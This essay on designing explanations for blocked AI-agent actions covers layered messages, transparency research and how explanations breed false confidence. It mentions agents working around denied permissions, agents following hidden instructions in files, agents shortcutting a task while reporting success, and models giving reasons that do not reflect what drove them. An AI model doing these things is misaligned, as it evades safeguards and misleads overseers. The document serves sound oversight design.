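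Designers of AI oversight shouldn't simply copy this. A browser maker can reasonably want nearly everyone to turn back, but an overseer is there partly to catch mistaken blocks. A design that pushes overseers towards upholding the block would raise both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Designers should use emphasis to show overseers how much attention to give, and should make the choices underneath look equally easy to pick.

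The first layer can describe severity in words. Anthropic graded agent sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged on a scale where 0 is a fully reversible action in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. Deleting rows from a production database is a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code is a 10. The examples are more informative than the numbers because they show how far the damage reaches and whether anyone can repair it. A first layer could say "affects customers' data and has no backup". Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts show whether and how an action can be rolled back. They based this suggestion on what practitioners said about deletions and haven't tested it.

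Single words are a poor way to convey how serious a danger is. Industrial labels use "danger", "warning" and "caution" for three grades of hazard, but researchers have repeatedly found that people don't see consistent differences between them. Colors are quicker to read, but some people respond only to the color. In *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities saw a browser warning, and one said he would accept the unsafe site if the warning were green.

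Color should show how soon the overseer must respond, as it does in graded cockpit alerts, so the words can describe how bad the damage would be. Anthropic's figures are a reason to save red for rare cases. Only 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode contained harm at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. These figures cover flagged sessions rather than blocked actions, but serious harm is probably uncommon among blocked actions too.

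The message also has to convey how sure the system is. According to eWeek, Felt's ideal browser warning would show people where the threat comes from, what data is at risk and whether the alert might be a false positive, but eWeek doesn't report a test of the false positive part. For an agent, the most useful distinction may be between a check that found a danger and one that failed to return a verdict. Claude Code denies the action in both cases, so the second needs its own wording, such as "The safety check gave no answer, so the action did not run."

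A percentage is harder to justify because "90% sure" could refer to the probability that the website is public, that publishing would do harm, or that the user hadn't agreed to it. If a team has reviewed enough past blocks to know how often a particular rule is right, that figure belongs in the reasons layer, where there is room to explain what it measures.

### Who is in control now

A blocked agent in Claude Code usually tries another approach, though an overseer may assume it has stopped. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits they had tried to set.

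Herrmann (2025), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses a self-parking car to explain what an interface for human intervention should provide. A driver who sees a group of preschoolers coming can halt the parking until they have passed. The interface should then show her whether the car has started moving again and keep her from forgetting that she stopped it. Herrmann also wants it to show selected parts of what the system is doing and suggest possible steps. The argument is conceptual, but not knowing whether a machine is moving is clearly dangerous.

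In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviewers that offer little transparency or control. When a reviewer acts alone, the first layer may be the only place where a user learns the agent's state. That layer should end with one of a few fixed phrases: "the agent is waiting for you", "the agent is trying another way", or "the agent has stopped".

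The reply needs similar care because "deny" can mean "don't run this command" or "don't do anything of this kind". Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say which they mean. For the blocked upload, a user could then refuse one public website or all of them.

### Sorting by abstraction and reading time

McDermott and Folds (2022), in *Construal level theory in the design of informational systems*, propose a general method for deciding what goes into each layer. It is based on a theory from social psychology that people think about things more abstractly when they seem distant in time or space, socially remote or unlikely. They use the theory to define six levels of information for military command. The first is an executive summary of two or three sentences and one picture, which takes no more than ten seconds to take in. The sixth holds every detail and log. They compare the levels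 to baseball, where one fan wants only the final score and another wants every pitch.

*Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) adapts the scheme for air traffic controllers at Alicante airport in Spain. An AI assistant there suggests the order in which aircraft should use the single runway.

| Level | What the controller sees | Reading time |
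|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of expected traffic | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | The suggested change of order and the main reason | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | The data that led to the change | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | A log of all changes, for review after the shift | 1 to 5 minutes |

The team started from the controllers' tasks and dropped levels that the controllers found unnecessary. In early consultations, controllers wanted to open more detail when traffic was light and see only a brief reason when it was heavy. After trying several wordings for an aircraft's place in the order, the team chose the shortest, which gives the time the aircraft should use the runway.

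So far the evidence consists of early sessions with rough prototypes. Venditti and colleagues planned a final validation for the end of 2025, using a realistic prototype, and they report no figures on whether controllers decided faster or better. McDermott and Folds describe a concept and a prototype, and the reading times they give are design targets.

The underlying psychology, construal level theory, has replicated poorly. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) reported four experiments with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Distance in time changed how abstractly people thought by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study, and distance in space changed it by 0.04, compared with 0.55. How unlikely an event was had almost no effect. Social distance at first had an effect of 0.27 in the opposite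 direction from the one predicted, but this disappeared when the researchers corrected for a flaw in the answer options. They call the results a "critical challenge" for the theory. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a conference on improving psychological research, repeated 20 published studies with larger samples, and 19 failed to replicate.

Layers are useful even without this theory, because people under time pressure can read less, however distance affects their thinking. Setting a time limit for each level is useful too. The theory could do harm if a designer took it as a reason to make the first layer abstract. "Unsafe data transfer prevented" is abstract, and although it takes only a second or two to read, it gives the overseer nothing to recognise. The fire commanders and nurses worked from particular signs, such as smoke that stayed dark or a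 heel that kept bleeding. The Alicante team's runway times are also concrete, so their design may be better than the theory behind it. A first layer should be short and specific, with the same kind of facts as the layers below it but fewer of them.

### Two first layers for the blocked upload

A poor first layer repeats the command:

> Permission denied: gh gist create report.md --public
> Rule: Data Exfiltration
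> Allow / Deny

The command, file name and two buttons are invented. The rule name comes from Claude Code, but Anthropic doesn't say which rule the classifier applied here.

A better version takes 39 words:

> You asked the agent to upload the report to the internal drive, but the upload failed.
> The agent then tried to post the report on a public website, where anyone could read it.
> A safety check stopped this before it ran, and the agent is waiting for you.

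Some of this is invented too. Anthropic doesn't say that the user had chosen the drive or that the agent did nothing while it waited.

In the poor version, the only sign of danger is the word "public" at the end of a line of code. A programmer who knows the command might spot it, but might miss it when tired, and other users would probably miss it. The better version opens with the request and puts the attempt directly below it, so a reader can immediately see the change from internal to public.

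Mentioning the failed upload explains why the agent went elsewhere. It also gives the user something to fix, since the report still has to reach someone.

"Readable by anyone" replaces the rule name with a consequence that the user can weigh against what they know about the report. The message doesn't call the report confidential, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it was.

"Permission denied" is also ambiguous. Computers show those words when a program lacks the right to open a file, so a user could mistake the block for another technical fault like the one on the drive. The better version says that a safety check blocked the action and that this attempt published nothing. It doesn't cover earlier attempts, which the user would have to look up in the record.

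The "Allow" button offers an option that doesn't work, since auto mode never approves sending data outside. More useful buttons would let the user retry the drive, name another internal destination, or stop the task. They would go below the message so that the user understands the situation before choosing. The panel could be amber, like a cockpit caution light.

### Has the message already decided?

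The main objection to naming the situation in the message is that this makes the judgement for the overseer. An overseer who reads "data leak prevented" is unlikely to ask whether there was a leak, and one who only confirms the classifier's verdict adds nothing to it.

Research on warnings partly supports this objection. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) tested warnings about unreliable websites. People clicked through 33 of 40 warnings that appeared beside the content, but only 18 of 40 that filled the page. However, seven people left the full-page warning without reading it because they assumed it was about a virus or some other harm. The designers wanted people to leave, but these seven would presumably have left even if the warning had been a mistake. Chrome's redesign also changed behavior much more than understanding.

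A first layer can reduce this problem by showing the cue and the departure before any verdict. The better message for the blocked upload avoids the words "leak", "unsafe" and "violation". It gives the request, then the attempt, and only then mentions that a check stopped it. A user who had wanted the report made public would see that the block was a mistake. Suppose the first line read "You asked for: a post on our public project page", followed by the same attempt to post on a public website. The two lines would match, and the block would look wrong. Designers can quickly check a draft by asking whether a mistaken block would look mistaken in the same format.

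The reply has limits. The overseer knows that the system blocked something, and that is a verdict even if the message mentions it late. Choosing the cues also takes judgement. If the user had published similar reports on that site every month, leaving this out would make a routine upload look alarming. Neutral wording also leaves more for the reader to work out. Anthropic's testers approved most of the plainly dangerous commands they saw, so the message may need to name the kind of danger for some overseers, at least until they have had some training.

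For most overseers, the best compromise is probably to describe what is observable, such as "a report on its way to a public website", and leave words like "leak" to the person who can find out whether they apply. Timing is a separate question, and researchers have run experiments on whether people judge better when they commit to an answer before seeing the system's verdict.

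## Writing the deeper layers: reasons, forecasts and doubts

An overseer who reads that a safety check stopped an agent from publishing a report may want to know more before replying. An overseer who can spare half a minute can read the reasons layer, and one who wants to see the evidence can go to the record layer. Two frameworks can help a designer decide what to put in these layers. Both start from Mica Endsley's description of situation awareness as perceiving, comprehending and projecting.

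### Two frameworks for sorting the information

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out what a robot or software agent should show the person supervising it. They wrote for the US Army, and their model has three levels:

- Level 1: the agent's current state, goals, plans and proposed actions.
- Level 2: the reasoning behind those actions, including the limits the agent took into account.
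- Level 3: what the agent expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain these forecasts are.

In Endsley's account, each level of awareness builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate kinds of information. They suggest that someone short of time may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome, not the reasoning. This supports putting few reasons in the first layer and most of them in the next.

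They also point out that a good display won't always raise trust. If the display shows that a system is unreliable, people should trust the system less.

Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, extended the idea to AI systems in general, including those that only classify. Level 1 of SAFE-AI covers what the system did, and level 2 covers why. Level 3 covers what the system will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, and what would have to change for a different result. Goals move from level 1 to level 2, because a goal helps explain an action. The "what if" questions are new, and they suit a blocked action well because an overseer may want to know what the check would have allowed.

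Sanneman and Shah start from the person's task rather than from the agent. In their example, an engineer and a scientist supervise a rover on another planet. The engineer needs to know how full the battery is (level 1), how much power the trip to the next stop takes (level 2), and whether enough will remain for the experiment there (level 3). A skilled engineer might work out the third from the first two, but perhaps not in time. The scientist needs different facts, such as which features led the rover to classify a rock as it did, and would only lose time reading about the battery.

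A safety intervention involves two systems, the agent and the check that stopped it, and the overseer may have questions about both. The table applies the levels to the blocked upload.

| Level | About the agent | About the safety check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What happened | It tried to post the report on a public website | It stopped the post before it ran |
| 2. Why | The upload to the internal drive had failed | A rule forbids sending data outside, and the user had not mentioned a public site |
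| 3. What may follow | It may try another website | It would probably stop that too, but allow a retry of the drive |
| 3. Doubts | Its next choice of site is unknown | It cannot tell whether the user would agree to publication |

Levels and layers don't match one to one, because a level is a kind of information and a layer is a depth of explanation. The first layer for the blocked upload uses levels 1 and 2, since it mentions the failed upload. The reasons layer adds more from levels 2 and 3, and the record layer holds the evidence for all the layers above it.

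Level 2 needs care with language models because they can write a plausible reason for an action whether or not that reason produced it. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, had in mind agents that could display the constraints they had actually used in planning. Anthropic keeps the agent's own arguments away from its classifier so that they can't mislead it, and an overseer deserves similar protection. The reasons layer should explain the agent's behavior from recorded events, such as the failed upload. If it includes anything the agent wrote about its motives, it should label this as the agent's own account.

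### What people do with an agent's reasons

Chen's group and others have tested displays built on the model, mostly in simulated military tasks. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, asked people to send unmanned vehicles on missions. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. In three of every eight missions, the recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted. Overseers of coding agents face a similar problem when they have information about their own request that the classifier lacks.

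Each participant completed eight missions with the plan alone, eight with the plan and the agent's reasons, and eight with the plan, the reasons, and forecasts with their uncertainty. Of the 24 recommendations, 15 were good plans and nine were bad, so the design can yield both a hit rate and a false alarm rate.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, reports that people accepted 87% of the good plans when they saw reasons, 11 points more than with the plan alone, and 89% when they also saw the uncertainty. Reasons therefore cut the false alarm rate, here the share of good plans that people turned down, from about 24% to 13%. Mercado and colleagues found that overall performance kept rising up to the fullest display. Adding the uncertainty hardly changed how people handled good plans, so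 it probably helped them reject bad ones. Neither workload nor response time went up.

In *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright (2016) changed only a few words of the explanation. Sixty people each guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city while watching for threats and answering messages from a commander. An agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes. Six were wrong, and participants could tell which from the commander's updates. One group of 20 saw only the suggestion. Another group also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead. The last group saw the reason and how many hours old the report of it was.

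The hit rates and false alarm rates below follow from the average numbers of mistakes that Wright reports.

| What RoboLeader showed | Wrong suggestions rejected (hit rate) | Right suggestions rejected (false alarm rate) | Average trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 46% | 7% | 58.6 |
| Suggestion and reason | 81% | 9% | 54.4 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of report | 56% | 6% | 61.6 |

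Adding a two-word reason such as "dense fog" to a suggestion raised the hit rate from 46% to 81% and hardly changed the false alarm rate, probably because participants could compare the reason with what the commander had told them. They couldn't do that with a bare suggestion. For example, if the commander had just reported clear weather, a detour around fog made no sense.

Adding the age of the report undid most of the improvement. Wright chose this detail as an example of something a designer might well include even though users wouldn't know how to apply it. A fog report from four hours ago may or may not still hold, and nothing on the screen helped participants tell which. They accepted the suggestion without taking significantly longer to decide, so they apparently didn't resolve the question by thinking harder.

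Participants shown only a reason caught the most mistakes but trusted RoboLeader least. The difference in trust between them and the group shown no reasons could be chance, but the difference between them and the group shown the report's age probably isn't. If a team had tested these three messages by asking users which system they trusted, it would have picked the one with the report's age. Users who saw that message accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as those who saw only a reason.

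The share of correct decisions would also have misled the team. Out of 18 decisions, the groups averaged 14.1, 15.7 and 14.7 correct, and the overall difference wasn't statistically significant. Twelve of the suggestions were right and nearly everyone accepted them, which diluted the large difference on the other six.

In a second experiment, Wright gave participants information about the suggested route as well as the current one. RoboLeader's reasons then made little difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions, although the report's age was again associated with worse performance. Participants with more information about both routes also rejected more suggestions, whatever RoboLeader told them. Reasons seem to matter most to people who can't see the facts for themselves, which includes most overseers of AI agents because they join after the event. Easy access to the facts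 could therefore partly replace an explanation.

A few studies have involved professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues showed 34 ship navigators an automatic collision-avoidance system. The navigators interpreted 16 traffic situations, half in simple traffic and half in complex traffic. They saw one of four levels of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. More information improved their situation awareness without adding to their workload. When the display showed the system's reasoning, they understood its logic well even in complex traffic, but they took longer to understand what it had decided and what it was about to do.

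The researchers therefore advise care in time-critical uses. Their result supports putting reasons in a second layer, where they won't slow down someone who only needs to know what happened. The reported measures cover understanding and time, so they don't show whether the navigators would have overruled a bad maneuver. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports two experiments in which licensed crews in nuclear power plant simulators also benefited from seeing what automatic controllers and safety interlocks were doing.

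Some reasons don't need repeating in every message. Before a simulated ship task, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) told people which facts a decision aid used (*Transparent systems, opaque results*). These people followed the aid more often and did better, although the aid was imperfect. A team could likewise teach overseers once that the classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands, and keep the reasons layer for details specific to each case.

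### Forecasts and doubts

The evidence on forecasts and uncertainty is less consistent. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews several experiments from Chen's research programs. In one, participants monitored a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its next state better when the display showed forecasts as well as reasons. Also showing uncertainty, as a halo around map symbols, brought no further benefit. In a follow-up to Mercado and colleagues' vehicle study, people performed best when they saw forecasts and uncertainty together, but they took longer to respond.

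An earlier experiment with the same squad robot found less benefit. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, divided 45 students into three groups. One saw the robot's status, another saw its status and reasons, and the third saw its status, reasons, forecasts and uncertainty. Situation awareness did not differ between the groups. Trust rose during the experiment only in the group that saw reasons without forecasts. The report concludes that such displays could improve situation awareness, but its results don't support this. With only about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, whereas in the later experiment each person used every display.

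Bhaskara's review of this work also finds that adding reasons to a bare recommendation usually improved people's decisions. Further information sometimes helped, sometimes made no difference and sometimes did harm, and its effect on trust varied from study to study. The evidence comes largely from one network of researchers. Chen co-wrote the studies by Mercado and by Boyce and was Wright's mentor at the army laboratory. Many of the participants were students, though the navigators and the nuclear crews were exceptions.

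Chen's group usually added each level on top of the ones before, so forecasts came with reasons. The experiments therefore don't test the suggestion that people in a hurry can manage with actions and outcomes alone. Participants also saw the reasons without having to open anything, whereas an overseer using a layered explanation has to decide to look at them.

Differences in how the uncertainty was worded may explain some of the conflict between the studies. In the follow-up where showing uncertainty helped, the display stated what the agent didn't know and what it had assumed instead. Bhaskara gives an example from a search mission: the length of the search was uncertain, and "the agent assumes that the man will be found quickly." A supervisor can disagree with that assumption, whereas a halo on a map or the age of a report leaves the supervisor to work out what it implies. This explanation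 is a guess, because the studies differed in many other ways, but acting on it takes little effort.

For the blocked upload, "confidence: medium" would be the equivalent of the halo. A better statement is "The check had no information about whether you agreed to a public post, so it treated the post as unapproved." This tells the user which fact is missing, and the user can supply it. The age of a fact also needs explaining. Instead of "destination checked 6 hours ago", a message could explain that the site's owner may have changed the page's privacy setting since the last check.

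A forecast also has to be specific enough to verify, such as "the agent will probably look for another website" rather than "further policy violations are possible." Overseers can also use forecasts about the check to see which replies will work. In SAFE-AI, this means reasoning backward from the outcome someone wants to what would produce it. If the user wants the report delivered, it helps to know that the check would allow an upload to the internal drive. Designers should be cautious about sending that kind of detail to the agent as well, since an agent looking for a way past a rule could use it.

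Sanneman and Shah recommend helping people trust each function of a system as much as it deserves, because a self-driving car that does well on highways may do badly in cities. This is another reason to report how often the particular rule has been right instead of the classifier's overall accuracy.

All of this could make the reasons layer very long. Sanneman and Shah advise limiting both the amount of information in each explanation and the number of explanations given in a period. Their guide for the first limit is the old finding that short-term memory holds between five and nine items. Researchers disagree about how much to cut. Some have designed for the shortest sufficient explanation, while Sanneman and Shah cite a 2013 study in which completeness mattered more than brevity. A separate record layer makes the choice easier because a designer can keep the reasons short without discarding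 anything.

### Evidence for and against

A reasons layer of this kind still justifies a decision the system has already made. The computer scientist Tim Miller thinks this is the wrong purpose for an explanation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he compares current tools to a friend called Bluster, who always tells you what to do and then justifies it. Another friend, Prudence, asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would rather have, only three chose Bluster.

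The show of hands is weak evidence. Miller also cites experiments in which people least liked the methods that did most to reduce overreliance, so what people prefer may not be what helps them. The stronger argument comes from how experts think. Gary Klein, who studied the fire commanders, describes in later work how people use intuition to narrow a puzzle to a few likely explanations and then look for evidence about each one. Good decision makers look for evidence both for and against each explanation. A tool that gives one answer with supporting reasons doesn't help people look for evidence against that answer, and may fix their attention on it.

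Miller proposes dropping the recommendation and laying out the evidence for and against each possible explanation, including any the person suggests. The table applies this, using invented evidence, to the agent that tried to delete branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a remote server after a user asked it to "clean up old branches".

| Possible explanation | Evidence for | Evidence against |
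|---|---|---|
| The user meant only the branches on their own computer | The request did not mention the server | Their computer has no old branches |
| The user meant the server's branches too | They deleted branches there last month | A colleague changed two of these branches this week |

Neither row is enough to answer the question, but an overseer who reads the table knows to ask the colleague. The message "blocked: destructive action on a shared server" would be accurate, but it would not have led the overseer to ask.

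Miller recommends the method for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where the decision maker is accountable and has time to explore, which rules out the first layer. The method could work in the deeper layers, because an overseer often has a few minutes to consider a blocked action, although they will still know the check's verdict.

Choosing which explanations to list also takes judgement. If the agent was following an instruction hidden in a file it had read, and neither row mentions this, the table will make the true explanation harder to think of, so an overseer needs a way to add a row. Two columns of equal length can also make a weak case look as good as a strong one. Miller's paper is a position paper that relies on research about experts, whereas many overseers have little experience.

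A designer can adopt part of the idea without rebuilding the whole explanation, by including in every reasons layer the best available fact against the intervention. This requires specifying where the system looks for that fact, such as the user's other messages, earlier sessions and markings on the file. If the search finds nothing, the message should say where the system looked, so that the overseer doesn't conclude from a limited search that no such fact exists.

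### The record layer

Few people will open the record layer, but it lets an overseer find out whether the layers above it are true. For a blocked action it should contain:

- The exact action: the full command, and the file or data it would have touched.
- The destination: the complete address, who can read what is there, and how and when the system established this.
- The user's instructions, word for word.
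- The agent's earlier steps, with their results and times.
- The safety check's output, the rule it applied and the information it received.
- What happened afterwards, including proof that the action did not run.

The record should quote commands exactly, because a paraphrase like "delete old branches" could describe a command that removes three abandoned branches or one that removes every branch older than a day. Commands also often contain a placeholder for an address or a folder. The record should show what the placeholder stood for at the time, because that value can determine whether a file was going to a colleague or to a stranger.

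Even a complete record is hard to use if an overseer must read thousands of words to settle a specific doubt. Each statement in the first layer and the reasons layer should therefore link to the lines of the record that bear on it.

The link should go to a record that could show the statement to be false. Suppose the laboratory agent that measured one fruit fly instead of the whole group had written in its summary that the group's average speed was within the accepted range, and had linked to the final number. That number was within the range, so a scientist who followed the link would have been reassured. A link to the list of flies the agent measured would have exposed the shortcut immediately, because the list had only one entry.

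The same mistake is possible with the blocked upload. The statement "nothing has been published" could link to the log entry for the block, but that entry proves only that one attempt failed. It would look the same if the agent had posted the report somewhere else ten minutes earlier. The right record to link is the list of everything that left the computer during the session, which would include any earlier post.

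Writing explanations this way also makes whoever produces them, often another language model, more careful. A writer asked to name the record that would contradict "the agent was trying to steal data" won't find one, because logs don't record motives. The writer then has to cut the statement or narrow it to something like "the agent tried to send a file to an address outside the company". Before anyone reads the message, software can check that each link works, that quoted words appear in the record, and that counts are right. It can't reliably tell whether a link leads to the record that matters, so a person should review a sample.

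No existing record can refute a forecast, but the writer can link it to the live log and note which next step would prove it wrong.

If the agent can edit the log, a link to it is no better evidence than the agent's own statement, so the system has to store the log where the agent can't change it. The tool that carried out an action should write the log entry, because a drive's error message is stronger evidence of a failed upload than the agent's claim. A reviewer from another team may not be allowed to read the confidential report they are asked to judge, and may have to rely on its title and markings. Links can also make an explanation more convincing to readers who never open them, much as fluent text from a language model can persuade people when it is wrong (covered in the next section).

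### The deeper layers for the blocked upload

Anthropic published only two sentences about the blocked upload, so most of the details below are invented. The letters stand for links to the record.

> The internal drive refused the upload because your login had expired. Record C
>
> The agent chose the website itself. Your request mentioned only the drive. Record D
>
> The check applied a rule against sending data outside the company. Reviewers upheld 31 of the last 40 blocks under this rule. Record E
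>
> Against the block: in March you asked the agent to post the previous report on the same website. Record F
>
> Not known: whether this report may be public. The check did not see its contents and assumed that you had not agreed to publish it. Record G
>
> What may follow: if you name no destination, the agent will probably look for another website. If you log in again, the check should let it retry the drive. Record H

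Without the labels, this is 117 words and takes about half a minute to read. Its six entries fit within the limit Sanneman and Shah suggest. Records A and B support the first layer.

| Record | What it holds | What would show the statement to be false |
|---|---|---|
| A. The attempt | The full command, the file, the web address and its privacy setting | A private setting, or a different file |
| B. Outgoing data | Everything that left the computer during the session | An earlier transfer to an outside address |
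| C. The drive's reply | The error message and the time | A different error, or a later entry showing that the file arrived |
| D. The request | All the user's messages and the agent's commands | A message in which the user mentioned the website |
| E. The rule | Its text, the check's output, and the 40 past blocks with reviewers' verdicts | A different rule in the output, or a different count |
| F. The March post | The earlier request and the page it produced | A request for something else, or a page that only staff could open |
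| G. The check's view | The information the check received | The report's text, or a message agreeing to publication |
| H. What comes next | The list of approved destinations, and the live log | The drive missing from the list, or the agent doing something else |

The March post is evidence against the block. It makes an innocent explanation plausible and gives the user something definite to compare, but it doesn't prove that the check was wrong, because the earlier report may have been a summary that the company had cleared for release. A user who remembers clearing both reports will conclude that the block was a mistake. If the user sees instead that the March report was a press summary and this one contains customers' names, they will leave the block in place and be less tempted to treat the website as the usual place to post reports.

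The figure of 31 out of 40 also gives the user reason both to trust the rule and to doubt it. The rule is usually right, but reviewers overturned nine of its 40 recent blocks, and the user can open those nine to see whether any resemble this case.

Most users could stop after the first entry of the reasons layer, log in to the drive again and tell the agent to retry. Record B is still worth opening, because it could show an earlier transfer to an outside address. In that case someone may already have read the report, which is a bigger problem than the block.

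## How explanations create false confidence

A user who reads that the internal drive refused an upload, and sees a link to the evidence, may feel surer without clicking the link. If the statement is wrong, the link has made the user more confident in a mistake. Explanations can raise confidence without raising accuracy in at least four ways:

- Fluent reasons persuade people, whether or not the reasons are good.
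- People take a long explanation as a sign of knowledge.
- Having an explanation feels like understanding.
- Knowing that more detail exists reassures people who never read it.

Many experiments bear on fluent reasons, but the evidence that unread detail reassures people is mostly indirect.

An AI's answer can also create false confidence without an explanation. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions, chosen because the AI got them wrong, and let them leave any unanswered. People with access to the AI almost never said "I don't know". They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Researchers can therefore attribute false confidence to an explanation only if they compare people who saw it with people who saw the same advice without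 it.

### Fluent reasons persuade

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that made that comparison. In it, 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 real proposals for a health competition run by MIT Solve, a platform for social ventures, and decided whether each was good enough for the next round. They made 3,002 decisions, working without AI, with only a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with a recommendation and written reasons for it.

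The researchers have since revised their conclusions, and the journalist Heather Wright describes the newest version in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026). Judged against an expert panel's choices, evaluators made better decisions when GPT-4 gave only a recommendation, but not when it added reasons, even though the reasons made them more inclined to follow it. Most of the harm came when GPT-4 gave reasons for rejecting a proposal. Evaluators tended to go along with these rejections, and they turned down more proposals that the panel would have advanced. The researchers think the reasons worked by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification."

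The 2025 conference version reported a more favorable result for reasons. People with either kind of AI help did better than people working alone, and reasons added no benefit over a bare recommendation. Léonard Boussioux, one of the researchers, said much the same in an interview for Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?*. In both versions, reasons made people more compliant without making their decisions better than bare recommendations did. The versions differ on whether adding reasons cancels the benefit of the AI's advice, so that finding is less certain.

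*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, from the technology consultancy Okoone, reports that evaluators agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time when they saw its recommendations, with or without reasons, and 54% of the time when they saw none. If these second-hand figures are right, giving reasons hardly changed how often people agreed overall, but did harm by changing which recommendations they followed.

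Lane and colleagues' early working paper on the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, found that evaluators followed the AI 12 points more often on subjective criteria when it gave reasons. Reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts. Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the paper, *The Future of Decision-Making*, called recommendations with reasons "particularly effective" for subjective criteria. But following advice more often improves decisions only if the advice is better than the judgement it replaces.

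A safety check that explains why it blocked a command also gives reasons for a rejection. If overseers respond as these evaluators did, well-written reasons for mistaken blocks will raise the false alarm rate. We can't tell from the experiment how large the effect would be for overseers, because its only standard of a right answer was the panel's opinion, and rejecting a proposal has different consequences from stopping a command.

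Puzzles with known answers give a cleaner measure. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people chose the shape that completed a visual pattern. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its written explanation found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw only the AI's estimate of its chance of being right. But each group had only 20 people, and the differences between the groups with AI help fell slightly short of statistical significance. In August 2026, the researchers replaced their paper's original title, "The Persuasion Paradox", with a more cautious one and removed the word "persuasion" from the text.

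The concern that explanations create false confidence predates explanations written by language models. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues reported that explanations led people to accept more wrong recommendations from an AI and did not improve how well the person and AI performed together.

People may not notice that an AI's reasons have persuaded them. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a randomised trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with a coding agent. Each of several decisions had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent argued for. On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. More than half later rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking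 points and only 15% mentioned the agent.

The trial had no group that saw the agent's choice without its arguments, so the arguments may not account for the whole effect. It also doesn't measure errors, since both options were defensible. It does cast doubt on the common safeguard of making overseers write down why they approved an action, because an overseer could write down the agent's own reasons and sincerely believe them.

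### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Persuasive reasons could be valuable if they showed what drove the system's decision, but a language model's reasons may not. A model produces its reasons the same way it produces its answer, by generating text that fits what came before. Training favors text that people or automatic graders approve of. This process doesn't guarantee that the reasons describe the computation behind the answer.

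Reasoning that a model writes before it acts can shape the action, but it may leave out a stronger influence. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints in questions for models trained to reason at length. The rate at which models mentioned a hint they had used was often below 20%. Newer models may do better, but an overseer can't tell from a single explanation whether it is faithful.

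Suppose the agent in the blocked upload wrote, "I used the public site because the drive was down." An overseer can confirm from the log that the drive refused the upload, but not that this is why the agent chose a public site instead of asking the user for help. After finding part of the explanation true, the overseer may come to believe the rest too.

### Arguments for one side or both

The previous section recommended including the best available fact against an intervention. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested a similar idea in May 2026. They asked people to judge whether AI answers to hard problems from an exam-based test set were right. Half the answers were wrong. The participants lacked the expertise to solve the problems, so they mostly had to rely on what the AI had written.

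Five groups of 25 people saw different material. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw reasons in favor of the answer, the model's reasoning trace (the working it writes before answering), a summary of that trace, or arguments both for and against the answer.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
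| Reasons in favor | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

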